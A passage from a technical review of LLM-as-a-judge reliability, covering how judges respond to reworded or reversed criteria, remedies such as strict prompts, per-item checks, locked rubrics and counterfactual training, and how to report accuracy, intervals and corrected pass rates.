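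Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, reworded whole judging prompts. They gave five models five versions of each prompt and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two sets of verdicts. Repeating the same prompt five times gave a kappa of 0.89. Rewording it gave an average of 0.40 in their main results, although they also cite 0.24. Agreement was highest (0.69) when judges checked whether an answer was grounded in evidence and lowest (0.26) when they judged the overall quality of a dialogue. This fits Kim and colleagues' suggestion that judges are more consistent when they have something external to check.

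Despite these changes, the five versions correlated almost equally well with human ratings. On the three datasets with public ratings, the original prompt's correlation was at most 0.02 below that of the best version. An evaluator who validated each version separately would probably have approved all of them. Hong and colleagues also tested reworded and reordered rubrics, and found that their method, which fixes the scoring rules in advance, kept a fairly stable weighted kappa with human scores. But stable agreement with people doesn't guarantee that the individual scores stayed the same.

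A benchmark also covers only its own kind of text. According to *When Rubrics Backfire*, rubric edits that pass benchmark validation have lowered accuracy in other domains by up to 27.9%.

### Checking that the meaning stayed the same

A changed verdict counts against the judge only if the two wordings mean the same thing. Subasic and colleagues ask in one prompt whether a response is "understandable" and in another whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense legal explanation can be understandable with effort but not easy to comprehend, so a judge that answers yes to the first question and no to the second may be right both times.

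Subasic and colleagues checked whether the paired prompts were equivalent. Human raters gave the pairs an average of 76 out of 100 for requiring the same task, and a program that compares the meaning of sentences gave them a similarity of 0.93. Neither score rules out a difference on particular texts. Similarity scores are especially weak evidence, because "prefer the longer answer" and "prefer the shorter answer" have the same subject and nearly the same words. Across the prompts, similarity didn't predict how stable the verdicts were, but it ranged only from about 0.92 to 0.95, so a relationship would have been hard to detect.

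Two logically equivalent wordings of an item can stop being equivalent when the judge has to choose from a fixed set of verdicts. Han and Kim allowed "met", "violated" and "not applicable". Suppose an item says "if the client has not asked for advice, ask about the situation first", and the client has asked for advice. A judge could reasonably answer "met", because nothing violated the item, or "not applicable", because the condition doesn't hold. Rewriting the condition as an exception ("this does not apply if...") encourages "not applicable". Some of the changed verdicts may therefore reflect an unclear answer format. Claude also wrote all the items, and no person reviewed them before the experiment.

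In a better check, someone who didn't write the rewording first looks for a text that satisfies one version and violates the other. A single clear example is enough to reject the pair. People then apply both versions to a sample of texts. If they change their verdicts on 8% of texts when the wording changes, and on 5% when they see the same wording twice, the rewording accounts for about three percentage points. An evaluator shouldn't blame an automated judge if its verdicts show a similar increase in changes when the wording changes.

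Subasic and colleagues ran part of this check by having ten people apply the reworded instructions. Their agreement was 0.80 by Fleiss' kappa, twice the judges' average, but only 0.63 by Krippendorff's alpha, a related coefficient. Either figure suggests that differences in meaning explain only part of the judges' instability.

Some changes to a rubric should change the verdict. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted HealthBench rubrics to Japanese medicine and graded identical replies under the adapted and the machine-translated versions. Verdicts changed on 17.7% of the modified items, compared with 7.3% when the judge simply graded again. Some edits replaced a foreign emergency number with Japan's 119, so a reply that tells the patient to call 119 should fail the translated item and pass the adapted one. Other edits only improved the translation. The difference of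 about ten percentage points therefore includes both verdicts that correctly followed a new standard and any sensitivity to wording. An evaluator has to sort the edits by type to separate the two.

If "helpful" in a rubric could mean either complete or quick to use, clarifying that it means complete should change some verdicts. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without human labels made judges agree more with each other but no more with people. The judges may have converged on a reading that the people didn't share.

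The direction of the changes can suggest that a new wording is stricter, but can't prove it. If the wording is stricter, most changes will be from pass to fail, while random variation should produce changes in both directions. But a judge that tends to fail negated items would also produce mostly changes from pass to fail, even if the meaning stayed the same. Human verdicts under both wordings can distinguish a stricter standard from this tendency, because people's verdicts should also become stricter if the standard did.

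## Ways to make a judge follow its criterion

Researchers have tried to make judges follow their criteria by changing the prompt, checking each criterion separately, and training the judge. Changing the prompt takes the fewest resources. Separate checks require several times as many calls, and training requires labelled data and computing time. Few of these researchers tested whether the modified judge changes its verdict when the criterion changes.

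### Telling the judge to follow the criterion strictly

Uyar reran his criterion families with a prompt that told the judge more forcefully to follow the criterion. Each cell gives the result under the ordinary prompt, then under the strict one.

| Collection and judge | Base accuracy | Group criterion fidelity | Fidelity gap | Criterion sensitivity | Criterion invariance | Order disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
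| QA-Key, Qwen | 1.000 to 1.000 | 0.983 to 1.000 | 0.017 to 0.000 | 0.985 to 1.000 | 0.998 to 1.000 | 0.007 to 0.000 |
| QA-Key, Llama | 1.000 to 0.980 | 0.972 to 0.975 | 0.028 to 0.005 | 0.972 to 0.995 | 1.000 to 1.000 | 0.180 to 0.377 |
| BioRubric, Qwen | 0.783 to 0.863 | 0.498 to 0.670 | 0.285 to 0.193 | 0.740 to 0.849 | 0.896 to 0.927 | 0.292 to 0.203 |
| BioRubric, Llama | 0.727 to 0.577 | 0.217 to 0.132 | 0.510 to 0.445 | 0.429 to 0.399 | 0.775 to 0.676 | 0.944 to 0.998 |

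Qwen improved on every measure that had room for improvement. It made no mistakes on QA-Key. On BioRubric, it got every verdict right in 402 of the 600 families, up from 299, but the remaining third still had at least one wrong verdict. Base accuracy and criterion sensitivity both rose, so the narrower gap reflects a better judge.

On BioRubric, the number of families Llama judged correctly throughout fell from 130 to 79. Almost every verdict now depended on which candidate came first, and ties rose from 3.5% to 8.8% of items. In the family about Claude Sautet, the two orders gave different verdicts under all four criteria, and averaging them produced a tie on the base item.

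Llama barely improved on QA-Key, failing 15 families instead of 17. The gap nearly closed, but mostly because Llama made 12 mistakes on base items, where it had previously made none, and a family with a wrong base verdict doesn't count towards the gap.

Uyar concludes that extra emphasis helps only when the items are already clear-cut. A plausible reason is that a judge that gives the answer key more importance will detect the match on QA-Key, but an instruction to be strict doesn't tell it how to interpret the weights on BioRubric.

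But his figures don't support the word "only". The strict prompt repaired 103 BioRubric families for Qwen, about a third of its failures, and a net two QA-Key families for Llama. The choice of model seems to have mattered at least as much as the type of item. He tested two small models and one strict prompt, so it is hard to say more.

Some "strict" prompts change the criterion. The strict prompt in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) instructs the judge to reject a response for any material error, whereas the standard prompt instructs it to choose the better or correct response. An evaluator who adopts such a prompt has to recheck which response should win.

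Longer instructions don't reliably make a judge follow its criterion either. Lee and colleagues, who gave judges false reference answers, report that detailed instructions, worked examples and requests to reason step by step did not solve the problem. Extended reasoning helped much more, both in that study and in one by Pan and colleagues, who gave judges an explicit rule for conflicting criteria. If a model has a reasoning mode, switching it on is therefore a better early experiment than adding more emphasis to the prompt.

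### Judging one criterion at a time

An evaluator can also give the judge less to do. For a BioRubric family, the judge could answer four yes-or-no questions: whether each of the two biographies mentions happiness, and whether each mentions management. A program would then use the weights to add up the points. The judge isn't given the weights, so it can't misread them, and the program applies any change to them automatically.

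A mistake on an individual question can still produce the wrong winner. Suppose the judge overlooks the mention of management. Under the earlier rubric (occupation 2 points, happiness 3, management 1), the happiness biography wins 5 to 2, which is correct. If the evaluator swaps the weights on happiness and management, it still wins, 3 to 2, which is wrong. The advantage of separate questions is that the evaluator can trace the error to one answer and correct it.

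Nobody has published this test on BioRubric. The closest evidence comes from *CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026), in which judges predicted which of two computer programs people would prefer. The main judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, matched the human label on 60.4% of 3,785 examples when it made one overall comparison. Five existing methods that graded each program separately against machine-written criteria matched it less often, at 48.1% to 55.0%. Comparing the two programs directly on each criterion raised the best of these methods from 55.0% to 61.8%.

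The lower scores don't show that separate grading makes a judge worse at following a rubric, because the labels record people's overall preferences, and a language model chose the criteria and could have chosen the wrong ones.

CriterAlign adds several steps to the direct comparisons:

1. When the programs tie on a criterion, a model splits it into up to two finer criteria and the judge compares the programs again.
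2. The judge repeats every comparison with the programs in the opposite order. The system discards any criterion on which the two verdicts conflict.
3. A final call to the judge weighs the remaining verdicts and picks a winner or declares a tie.
4. Throughout, the prompts include written guidance about what people tend to value. Claude Sonnet 4.6 derived it by comparing human votes with the judge's predictions on separate training examples.

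Together, these steps raised accuracy from 61.8% to 66.3%. Discarding order-dependent criteria added one point (63.6% to 64.6%), but the standard error of each accuracy is about 0.8 points. Guidance accounted for most of the rest. When Li and colleagues added the guidance to the single overall comparison, without splitting it into criteria, accuracy rose from 60.4% to 64.4%.

Discarding criteria is reasonable when a model has proposed them and some may be useless, but it is risky when a user has specified the rubric. If the system drops happiness from the rubric above because the judge's verdict on it changed with the order of the texts, the management biography wins by 3 to 2, and the system has replaced the user's criterion with a different one. The system can keep the item by averaging the verdicts from the two orders or by asking a person to decide it.

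Another weakness is that the final call leaves the trade-offs between criteria to a language model. Li and colleagues chose this because a serious error can outweigh several small advantages in style. But such a model may simply favour the answer that leads on more criteria, as Pan and colleagues found. If a rubric states its weights, a program should apply them.

### Fixed rubrics with required evidence

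RULERS, a system built by Hong and colleagues, fixes the interpretation of a rubric before grading begins. A language model turns the rubric into a checklist with score levels and rules about evidence, and the system uses that checklist unchanged for every text in the task. For each item, the judge gives a mark of 0, 1 or 2 and cites evidence from the text. Where possible, a program checks that the citation satisfies the evidence rules.

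The system combines the marks for each quality, such as organisation, by a fixed formula:

μ = (sum of the marks) / (2 × number of items)

Marks of 2, 1, 1 and 0 give 4/8, or 0.5, which corresponds to a 3 on a five-point scale. In the last step, calibration, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 200 human-scored texts so that the final scores follow the human scale even if the judge is generally too harsh or too generous.

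RULERS agreed with human scores better than four other methods in 14 of 16 combinations of dataset and judge. On a set of student essays, GPT-4o-mini's quadratic weighted kappa rose from 0.458 with direct grading to 0.708 with RULERS. Calibrating the direct scores in the same way raised kappa to 0.541, so calibration alone explains about a third of the improvement.

It is less clear how much the locked checklist and the evidence each contribute. Removing either one lowered agreement on all four datasets, although each of the eight drops was small enough to be due to chance.

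Hong and colleagues tested reworded and reordered rubrics but no reversed ones. The checklist could well help with a reversed rubric, because an evaluator can inspect each new item before grading starts. Calibration could make the judge less likely to follow the new rubric. If the human scores were based mainly on organisation, the fitted model will keep giving organisation a large weight even when the new rubric has a different criterion. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a substantially different task may need a new checklist and new calibration. They also warn that a checklist built from a vague rubric may be just as vague.

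### Training on counterfactual texts

A small judge can learn a criterion from replies labelled pass or fail. But replies to different questions differ in many ways, so the labels don't show which difference matters. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding a second reply to each training example. If the original reply passes the criterion, DeepSeek-V3.2 writes a reply to the same question that should fail, and vice versa. DeepSeek-R1 then compares the two replies in both orders, and the pair enters the training data only if both verdicts match the intended labels.

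The judge, Qwen3-8B, learns from the original examples and the pairs together, although in use it grades one reply at a time. Earlier work had trained one model on each kind of data and averaged their weights. Zangooei and colleagues explain why joint training can do better with an approximation, which for a single weight is

θ = (w h₁ θ₁ + (1 − w) h₂ θ₂) / (w h₁ + (1 − w) h₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the best values of the weight for the single-text task and the pair task, w is the share of single-text examples, and h₁ and h₂ measure how quickly errors grow as the weight moves away from each best value. Suppose the best values are 1 and 3, the data are split equally, and the pair task is much less sensitive to the weight (h₂ = 0.1, against h₁ = 1). Joint training gives about 1.18, close to the best value for the single-text task, while averaging the two models equally gives 2.

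Zangooei and colleagues tested six criteria, including factual correctness, hallucination and whether a text sounds machine-written. They measured macro-F1, an accuracy-like score that counts passes and fails equally:

| Judge | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 74.5 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, no extra training | 78.6 |
| Averaged models, best setting for each criterion | 86.6 |
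| Qwen3-8B trained on single texts | 87.9 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on single texts and pairs | 90.4 |

Most of the lead over Gemini comes from ordinary training on labelled examples. The pairs added 2.5 points on average. The largest gain was on hallucination (94.9 to 99.6), while the gain on safety leakage (88.6 to 89.6) was within run-to-run variation.

The tests never changed a criterion, and the design gives little reason to expect a benefit if they had. Each criterion has its own version of the judge, trained on pairs that reverse the text while the criterion stays fixed. Each version therefore learns to detect one quality, and a user who wants a different standard has to train another version.

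### Training a judge to keep rubric items apart

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* proposes a training method called SARA to keep items judged together from affecting one another's verdicts, an effect the paper also measured. SARA needs no human labels because the judge learns from a copy of itself.

The judge first writes an analysis of every item on the list. A copy of the judge then reads each part of the analysis with only the relevant item in its prompt, and computes how likely it would have been to write each word. Training moves the judge's word probabilities towards the copy's. The copy changes slowly, keeping 99.9% of its previous weights at each step, which gives the judge a stable target. Training also shuffles the items and sometimes adds irrelevant ones.

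Training raised the agreement between Qwen3-8B's separate and joint verdicts on ResearchQA from 77.4% to 91.4% of items. The share of answers on which the two verdicts matched for every item rose from 22% to 59%. The improvement carried over to other data. A Qwen3-14B judge trained on ResearchQA went from 72.2% to 82.0% agreement on FLASK, a set of general instructions. However, Qwen3-32B's agreement on HealthBench fell slightly, from 88.7% to 88.1%.

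Gains in consistency sometimes came with lower accuracy, at least with GPT-4.1 as the reference. Qwen3-8B's joint verdicts on HealthBench matched GPT-4.1's 77.3% of the time before training and 73.1% after, although the other three judges improved slightly. The trained judges also write more. Qwen3-8B's output on HealthBench grew from 405 to 611 tokens, which reduces the savings from using one call.

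SARA was tested with longer, shuffled and padded lists, but not with reversed items. If the judge ignores a criterion even when it is given that criterion alone, the trained copy will ignore it too.

### Agreement with labels and sensitivity to the criterion

A remedy can raise accuracy without making the judge follow its criterion more often. Take the hypothetical judge from the first section, which follows its criterion on half the items and its general taste on the rest. Two different repairs would each raise its accuracy on the original items to 95%:

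| Repair | Original items | Reversed items |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 60% |
| Taste agrees with the original criterion 90% of the time instead of 80% | 95% | 55% |
| Judge follows the criterion on 75% of items | 95% | 80% |

An ordinary test set can't distinguish the two repairs. CriterAlign's guidance may work partly in the first way, since it teaches the judge what people usually prefer, but the published accuracies can't show whether it does.

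There is limited direct evidence that these methods make judges more sensitive to their criteria. Uyar's strict prompt made Qwen more sensitive on both collections, and Llama on QA-Key, though with more errors on the base items. Pitis and colleagues got large gains in reward models by training them on reversal pairs. Tests with false answer keys and explicit rules also provide fairly direct evidence for extended reasoning.

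Training a judge on many stated principles may also help. Yu and colleagues used 150 principles, and Wang and colleagues used data containing 1,414, including negated ones such as "avoidance of repetition". But neither group's main test reversed the principle while keeping the replies the same.

The evidence for RULERS and for training on counterfactual texts is about agreement with labels, and the evidence for SARA is about stability. Kim and colleagues also aimed for stability when they averaged scores from an ordinary and a reversed scale. An evaluator can check any of these remedies by running the same criterion families before and after applying it. Bagaria and colleagues' reversed rubrics would be less suitable for this without stricter checks, because a remedy that only made the judge pass more replies could raise the number of changed verdicts.

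### Which remedy to try first

The table lists a suggested first remedy for each failure. "Inference" marks suggestions based on how the remedy works or on related results, without a direct test of the remedy on that failure.

| Observed failure | First remedy to try | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The judge keeps its verdict when the answer key changes | Use a model trained to reason at length | Tested with false answer keys |
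| The judge keeps its verdict when the rubric's weights change | Check each item separately and let a program apply the weights | Inference |
| The judge names a winner when the rubric determines none | State the decision rule and switch on extended reasoning | Tested on conflicting criteria |
| The verdict changes with the order of the candidates | Average the log-probabilities over both orders | Tested on two small judges |
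| The judge picks the same position almost every time, even under a changed prompt | Replace the judge | Inference |
| The verdict on one item depends on the other items | Use a separate call for each item | Removes the cause by design; the effect on accuracy is unclear |
| The verdict changes when someone rewords the rubric | Lock one checked version of the rubric | Tested for agreement with human scores, as part of RULERS |
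| Scores are consistently harsher or more generous than people's | Calibrate on texts that people have scored | Tested under unchanged criteria |
| A small judge often misapplies one fixed criterion | Train it on labelled texts and counterfactual pairs | Tested on six criteria with one model |
| A reward model prefers the same reply under every criterion | Put the criterion in the prompt and train on reversal pairs | Tested on reversed preferences |

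## What to report besides accuracy

An accuracy of 78% doesn't show whether a judge will follow a different rubric, or whether its verdict depends on which text comes first. Each line of the template below helps answer one such question. The figures are Uyar's results for Qwen2.5-14B on BioRubric, the biography collection, under the ordinary prompt.

| Line | Result | 95% interval | Decision it informs |
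|---|---|---|---|
| Judge configuration | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct; log-probabilities of "A" and "B" averaged over both orders. Not supplied: prompt text, model revision | | Whether the results apply to the judge someone plans to run |
| Test set | 600 families, four criteria each, 4,800 prompts | | Whether the texts resemble those the judge will grade |
| Base accuracy | 0.783 (470 of 600) | 0.75 to 0.82 | Whether to use the judge under the original criterion |
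| Criterion sensitivity | 0.740 (348 of 470) | 0.70 to 0.78 | Whether to reuse the judge under a different criterion |
| Criterion invariance | 0.896 (421 of 470) | 0.87 to 0.92 | Whether people can reword the rubric without retesting |
| Group criterion fidelity | 0.498 (299 of 600) | 0.46 to 0.54 | Which judge or remedy to choose if criteria will vary |
| Order disagreement | 0.292 of 2,400 items | 0.26 to 0.33 at the widest | Whether to run every comparison in both orders |
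| Ties | 7 of 2,400 items | | Whether the rule for ties could affect the results |
| Repeat-run baseline | Not supplied | | How much of the instability is random |
| Results per criterion | Not supplied | | Which criteria to leave to people |

The intervals are calculated from Uyar's rates. He could have filled in the last line by separating the families about notable works, awards and fields of work.

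On these figures, Qwen would be a poor choice for rubrics whose weights change, because it kept the old winner in about a quarter of the families where it had the base item right. A reader might also want its accuracy on the counterfactual items alone. The published rates only narrow this to between 58% and 80%, because they leave out Qwen's counterfactual results for the 130 families where it got the base item wrong. Publishing the number of families with each pattern of right and wrong verdicts would let readers calculate this accuracy and any other measure.

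If the judge writes out its verdicts, the report should also state how many replies contained no usable verdict. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 210 short science answers against ten-item checklists. Thirty replies didn't contain ten usable verdicts. Haiku was wrong on 4.72% of the items in the other 180, but its error rate across all 210 is 18.3% if every missing verdict counts as an error.

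### Intervals at the level of families

For a rate p measured on n families, the approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n)

For Qwen's criterion sensitivity, n is 470 and p is 0.74, so the interval is about plus or minus 0.04.

Uyar's interval for the gap comes from resampling. The evaluator draws 600 families at random from the 600 in the test, allowing repeats, and recalculates the measure. After repeating this a few thousand times, the evaluator takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The gap is also a share of families (171 of 600), so the formula applies to it too. It gives 0.249 to 0.321, and Uyar's resampling gave 0.250 to 0.322.

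The evaluator has to draw whole families rather than single rows. A draw of rows could include a family's base item without its counterfactual, and criterion sensitivity needs both. The four verdicts in a family also concern the same two texts, so they carry less information than four unrelated verdicts. Suppose a judge is right on 75% of 2,400 rows. The interval would be plus or minus 1.7 points if the rows were independent, but plus or minus 3.5 points if the verdicts in each family were always right or wrong together.

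Treating rows as independent can also make an interval too wide. A judge that ignores its criterion averages 50% accuracy over the base and counterfactual items in any sample of families, so the correct interval has zero width. Resampling rows instead of families would produce a wider one.

Order disagreement in the template is a rate over rows, and the width of its interval depends on how much the disagreements cluster within families. If they were independent, about 147 of Qwen's families would have none. In fact 184 have none, so the disagreements cluster somewhat, and the interval is between ±0.02 and ±0.04.

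When several families or texts share material, the evaluator should resample the larger unit. Zhu resampled the 13 questions that had usable verdicts, because answers to the same question share a checklist. The interval for Haiku's 4.72% error rate was 2.6% to 6.9%. Treating the 1,800 verdicts as independent would have given 3.7% to 5.7%, an interval less than half as wide. Chen and colleagues likewise resampled their base items when they compared judges' responses to different kinds of edit.

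An interval applies only to the kinds of criteria in the test. Qwen's interval of 0.70 to 0.78 comes from rubrics that weight one biographical fact against another, so it doesn't measure how Qwen would apply a rubric on tone.

An evaluator who runs two judges or prompts on the same families should draw the same families for both and calculate the difference in each draw. Qwen's sensitivity rose under the strict prompt, but the two figures cover 470 and 518 families, so some of the change could come from the different mix. The report should give both counts.

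### Correcting a judge's pass rate

Many evaluations report the share of a model's answers that a judge passed, as if it were the share that deserved to pass. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) correct this figure with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests.

Let θ be the true share of good answers. The judge passes a share q₁ of the good answers (its true-positive rate) and fails a share q₀ of the bad ones (its true-negative rate). The share it passes overall is then, on average,

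p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

and solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Statisticians call q₁, the share of good answers that the judge passes, "sensitivity", but it is unrelated to criterion sensitivity. Suppose 60% of answers are good, and the judge passes 90% of the good answers and fails 90% of the bad ones. It then passes 0.54 + 0.04 = 58% of all answers, and the correction gives (0.58 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 60%.

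People have to label a calibration set to estimate the two rates, and this adds uncertainty. For n judged answers, and a calibration set of m₁ good and m₀ bad answers, the variance of the corrected figure is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Having the judge grade more answers shrinks only the first term. In the example, with 100 good and 100 bad answers in the calibration set, the interval is about plus or minus 0.05 however many answers the judge grades. The good and bad answers usually contribute unequally to the interval's width, so Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first, then labelling more of whichever kind would narrow the interval most.

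#### When the criterion changes

Suppose the evaluator now gives the same judge a new rubric. The true share of good answers under it is again 0.60, but both of the judge's rates are only 0.65. The evaluator still has the old calibration set.

| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share the judge passes | 0.60 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Corrected with the old rates of 0.90 | (0.53 − 0.10) / 0.80 | 0.54 |
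| Corrected with the right rates of 0.65 | (0.53 − 0.35) / 0.30 | 0.60 |

The old correction removes almost none of the error, although a reader would assume it had corrected for the judge's mistakes. It can even make the estimate worse. If the judge becomes lenient under the new rubric, with a true-positive rate of 0.90 and a true-negative rate of 0.50, it passes 74% of the answers. Correcting with the old rates raises the estimate to 80%, further from the true 60%.

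Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the correction stays unbiased when the calibration and test sets differ, for example because one has more good answers. However, the two rates must stay the same, and there is no reason to expect that under a new criterion, so people have to label answers again.

Even then, the right correction may be too imprecise to use. With both rates at 0.65, the same 200 labels give an interval of about plus or minus 0.22, and narrowing it to plus or minus 0.05 would take roughly 18 times as many labels.

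The rates can also change when the judge applies the same criterion to a different model. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, where Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate. Raw verdicts from the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero by a wide margin.

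Fiedler recommends reporting J = q₀ + q₁ − 1, the denominator of the correction, separately for each model. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. In the biology comparison, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's, which indicated that the shared correction would fail. An evaluator can also report J separately for different criteria. In the example above, J falls from 0.80 to 0.30 when the rubric changes. For the small judge that Bagaria and colleagues tested on medical replies, J is 0.19 (0.59 + 0.60 − 1), so the correction would multiply any error in the numerator by about five.

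Another method, PPI++, starts from people's labels on the tested model's own answers and uses the judge only to refine them:

estimate = (share good in the labelled set) + λ × (judge's pass rate on the test set − its pass rate on the labelled set)

The method sets λ near zero when the judge's verdicts carry little information, so the estimate relies mostly on the human labels instead of becoming erratic. The method put Gemma ahead on the biology questions, but by about 15 points instead of five. It needs new labels for each model and each criterion.

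### What published advice asks for

Norman and colleagues propose a five-step minimum protocol for validating a judge:

1. Report Cohen's kappa with raw agreement, and treat kappa as the main figure.
2. Run every pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Repeat the evaluation at least three times.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one with preference labels and one with correctness labels.
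5. If repeat runs agree more than 95% of the time, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

Their results support the fourth step well. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench, which records preferences, and 20th on JudgeBench, which records correctness.

Norman and colleagues' argument for kappa is less convincing. On MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points, which they attribute to chance agreement. But they put chance agreement at about one in three, and at that rate 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, not the roughly 0.5 they report. Most of the gap probably comes from ties, which their raw figure excludes and kappa presumably includes. When Zheng and colleagues included ties, GPT-4 agreed with experts 66% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.49.

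Kappa also falls sharply when one label dominates, and *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves it out for this reason. If a person passes 95 of 100 texts, a judge passes 96, and they give the same label to 95, kappa is only 0.42. The same agreement on a balanced set would give 0.90. Readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer if a report gives the number of texts that both passed, both failed, only the person passed, and only the judge passed.

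The second step uses a measure that can miss order effects. Norman and colleagues define position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts for the first text. Qwen's bias under Uyar's strict prompt would be 0.006, far below Norman and colleagues' limit, although Qwen contradicted itself on about 20% of items. Order disagreement therefore also belongs in the report.

#### Reliability coefficients

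Some evaluators borrow reliability coefficients from educational testing. Zhu's main finding is that these coefficients may reflect differences among the texts instead of the quality of the judge. KR-20, one such coefficient, measures how consistently the items in a checklist rank the answers. It was 0.5223 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts, so a perfect judge would have seemed no more reliable than Haiku. In simulations with Haiku's error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality.

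Zhu therefore advises reporting any such coefficient next to the value it would have if every verdict were correct. He also recommends reporting error rates for each checklist item. Haiku accepted 10.4% of claims that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present, and five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. An evaluator could rewrite those five items, but couldn't identify them from a single coefficient. The study used one judge and artificial answers, but the objection to the coefficient doesn't depend on either.

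Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, first test whether a judge stays consistent when the prompt contains typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. They compare its judgments with people's only if it passes. They also require a reliability of at least 0.7, and take a lower value to mean that the model may be fundamentally unsuited to judging. Zhu objects that this measure of reliability, too, depends on how much the texts differ.

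#### Results for each criterion

Gupta and Kumar (2026) found in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* that reliability varied more between criteria than between judges. Four LLM judges scored summaries from 1 to 5. For each judge and criterion, Gupta and Kumar calculated how wide a range around the judge's score had to be to contain the human score at least 90% of the time. For every judge, the range covered about three of the five scores for relevance and nearly all five for fluency.

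They also propose using the width of the range to decide which individual summaries need a human grader. This is less persuasive, because the method extends every range by the same distance in both directions and cuts it off at 1 and 5. A summary that scores 5 can therefore get a narrower range than one that scores 3, even if both are equally hard to grade. A judge that is always two points too harsh would also get wide ranges, although adding two points would correct its scores.

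Other work also supports reporting results separately for each criterion. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), judges of explanations for software failures agreed with people on 74% to 88% of verdicts about causes and suggested actions, but on about 58% of verdicts about brevity. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that disagreement between judges varied across six safety criteria.

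The choice of judge can matter. In the tests by Choi and colleagues, GPT-4o was consistent across prompt versions for relevance, factual consistency and fluency but not for coherence. GPT-4o-mini passed on relevance and coherence but failed badly on factual consistency and fluency. An evaluator therefore needs results for each judge on each criterion.

#### The reliability of single verdicts

A report can also estimate how far to trust each verdict. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (by Ba, Mancenido and Pan) calculates a risk score for the majority verdict of several judges without using human labels. The score rises when the judges are collectively uncertain, when one judge's confidence doesn't match what the others' verdicts predict, and when verdicts change with the order of the answers or the style of the rubric. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, the majority was wrong on 34% of items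 overall and on 19.5% of the half with the lowest risk. The best simpler method reached 22.2%, so the improvement over it is modest.

The score would not flag confident judges that all share one taste and ignore the criterion.

#### What the advice leaves out

The advice agrees that raw accuracy or agreement isn't enough, but each proposal covers different checks:

| | Errors against human or known labels | Repeat runs | Order swap | Rewording | Results per criterion or item | Reversed criterion |
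|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fiedler | Yes | Optional | No | No | No | No |
| Zhu | Yes | No | No | Optional | Yes | No |
| Choi and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

None of them requires a test in which the criterion changes and the correct verdict reverses. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) goes further than most by breaking accuracy down by eight conditions, including factual errors, omissions, length and position, but these conditions vary the material being judged while the criterion stays the same.

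*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) varies the judge's instructions, asking for verdicts under a conservative, a neutral and a permissive rule. It counts a judge as robust when its verdict stays the same under all three. A judge that follows the rules should presumably pass some borderline replies under the permissive rule that it fails under the conservative one. This measure may therefore penalise judges for following their instructions, and it would give a perfect score to a judge that ignored the rules entirely.

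### Cost

A test with 100 of Uyar's families takes 800 prompts. If each prompt is 1,000 tokens, the input costs between $0.12 for GPT-4o-mini and $4 for Claude Opus 4.6 at the April 2026 prices that Norman and colleagues list. Output tokens cost extra, and a judge that reasons at length may produce many. Other checks can need more calls. Gupta and Kumar used 2,520 comparisons for each combination of judge and criterion to look for cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

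With 100 families and Qwen's results, the interval for criterion sensitivity would be about plus or minus 0.10. That is too wide to distinguish two similar judges, but narrow enough to detect a judge that mostly ignores its criterion.

People's time is likely to cost more than the prompts. If two people each spend two minutes deciding the winner under the base criterion and two more under the counterfactual one, 100 families of realistic texts take about 13 hours in total.

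### Judges with one fixed criterion

If a hospital checks discharge summaries against the same list every year and never reverses it, how the judge would respond to a reversed list is largely irrelevant. A labelled sample of the hospital's own summaries is enough to test the judge, as long as the summaries stay similar.

If a new model starts writing them, a judge that had relied on good writing as a sign of completeness could pass well-written summaries that leave out the medication list. A smaller protocol can catch this without changing the criterion:

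1. Have two people label about 200 current texts, and publish how many good and bad texts the judge passed and failed. At 90% accuracy, the interval is about plus or minus four points.
2. Add about 50 texts on which the criterion and general quality conflict, such as polished summaries with a required item missing and clumsy ones that are complete. Report these separately. A judge that follows general quality will get nearly all of them wrong.
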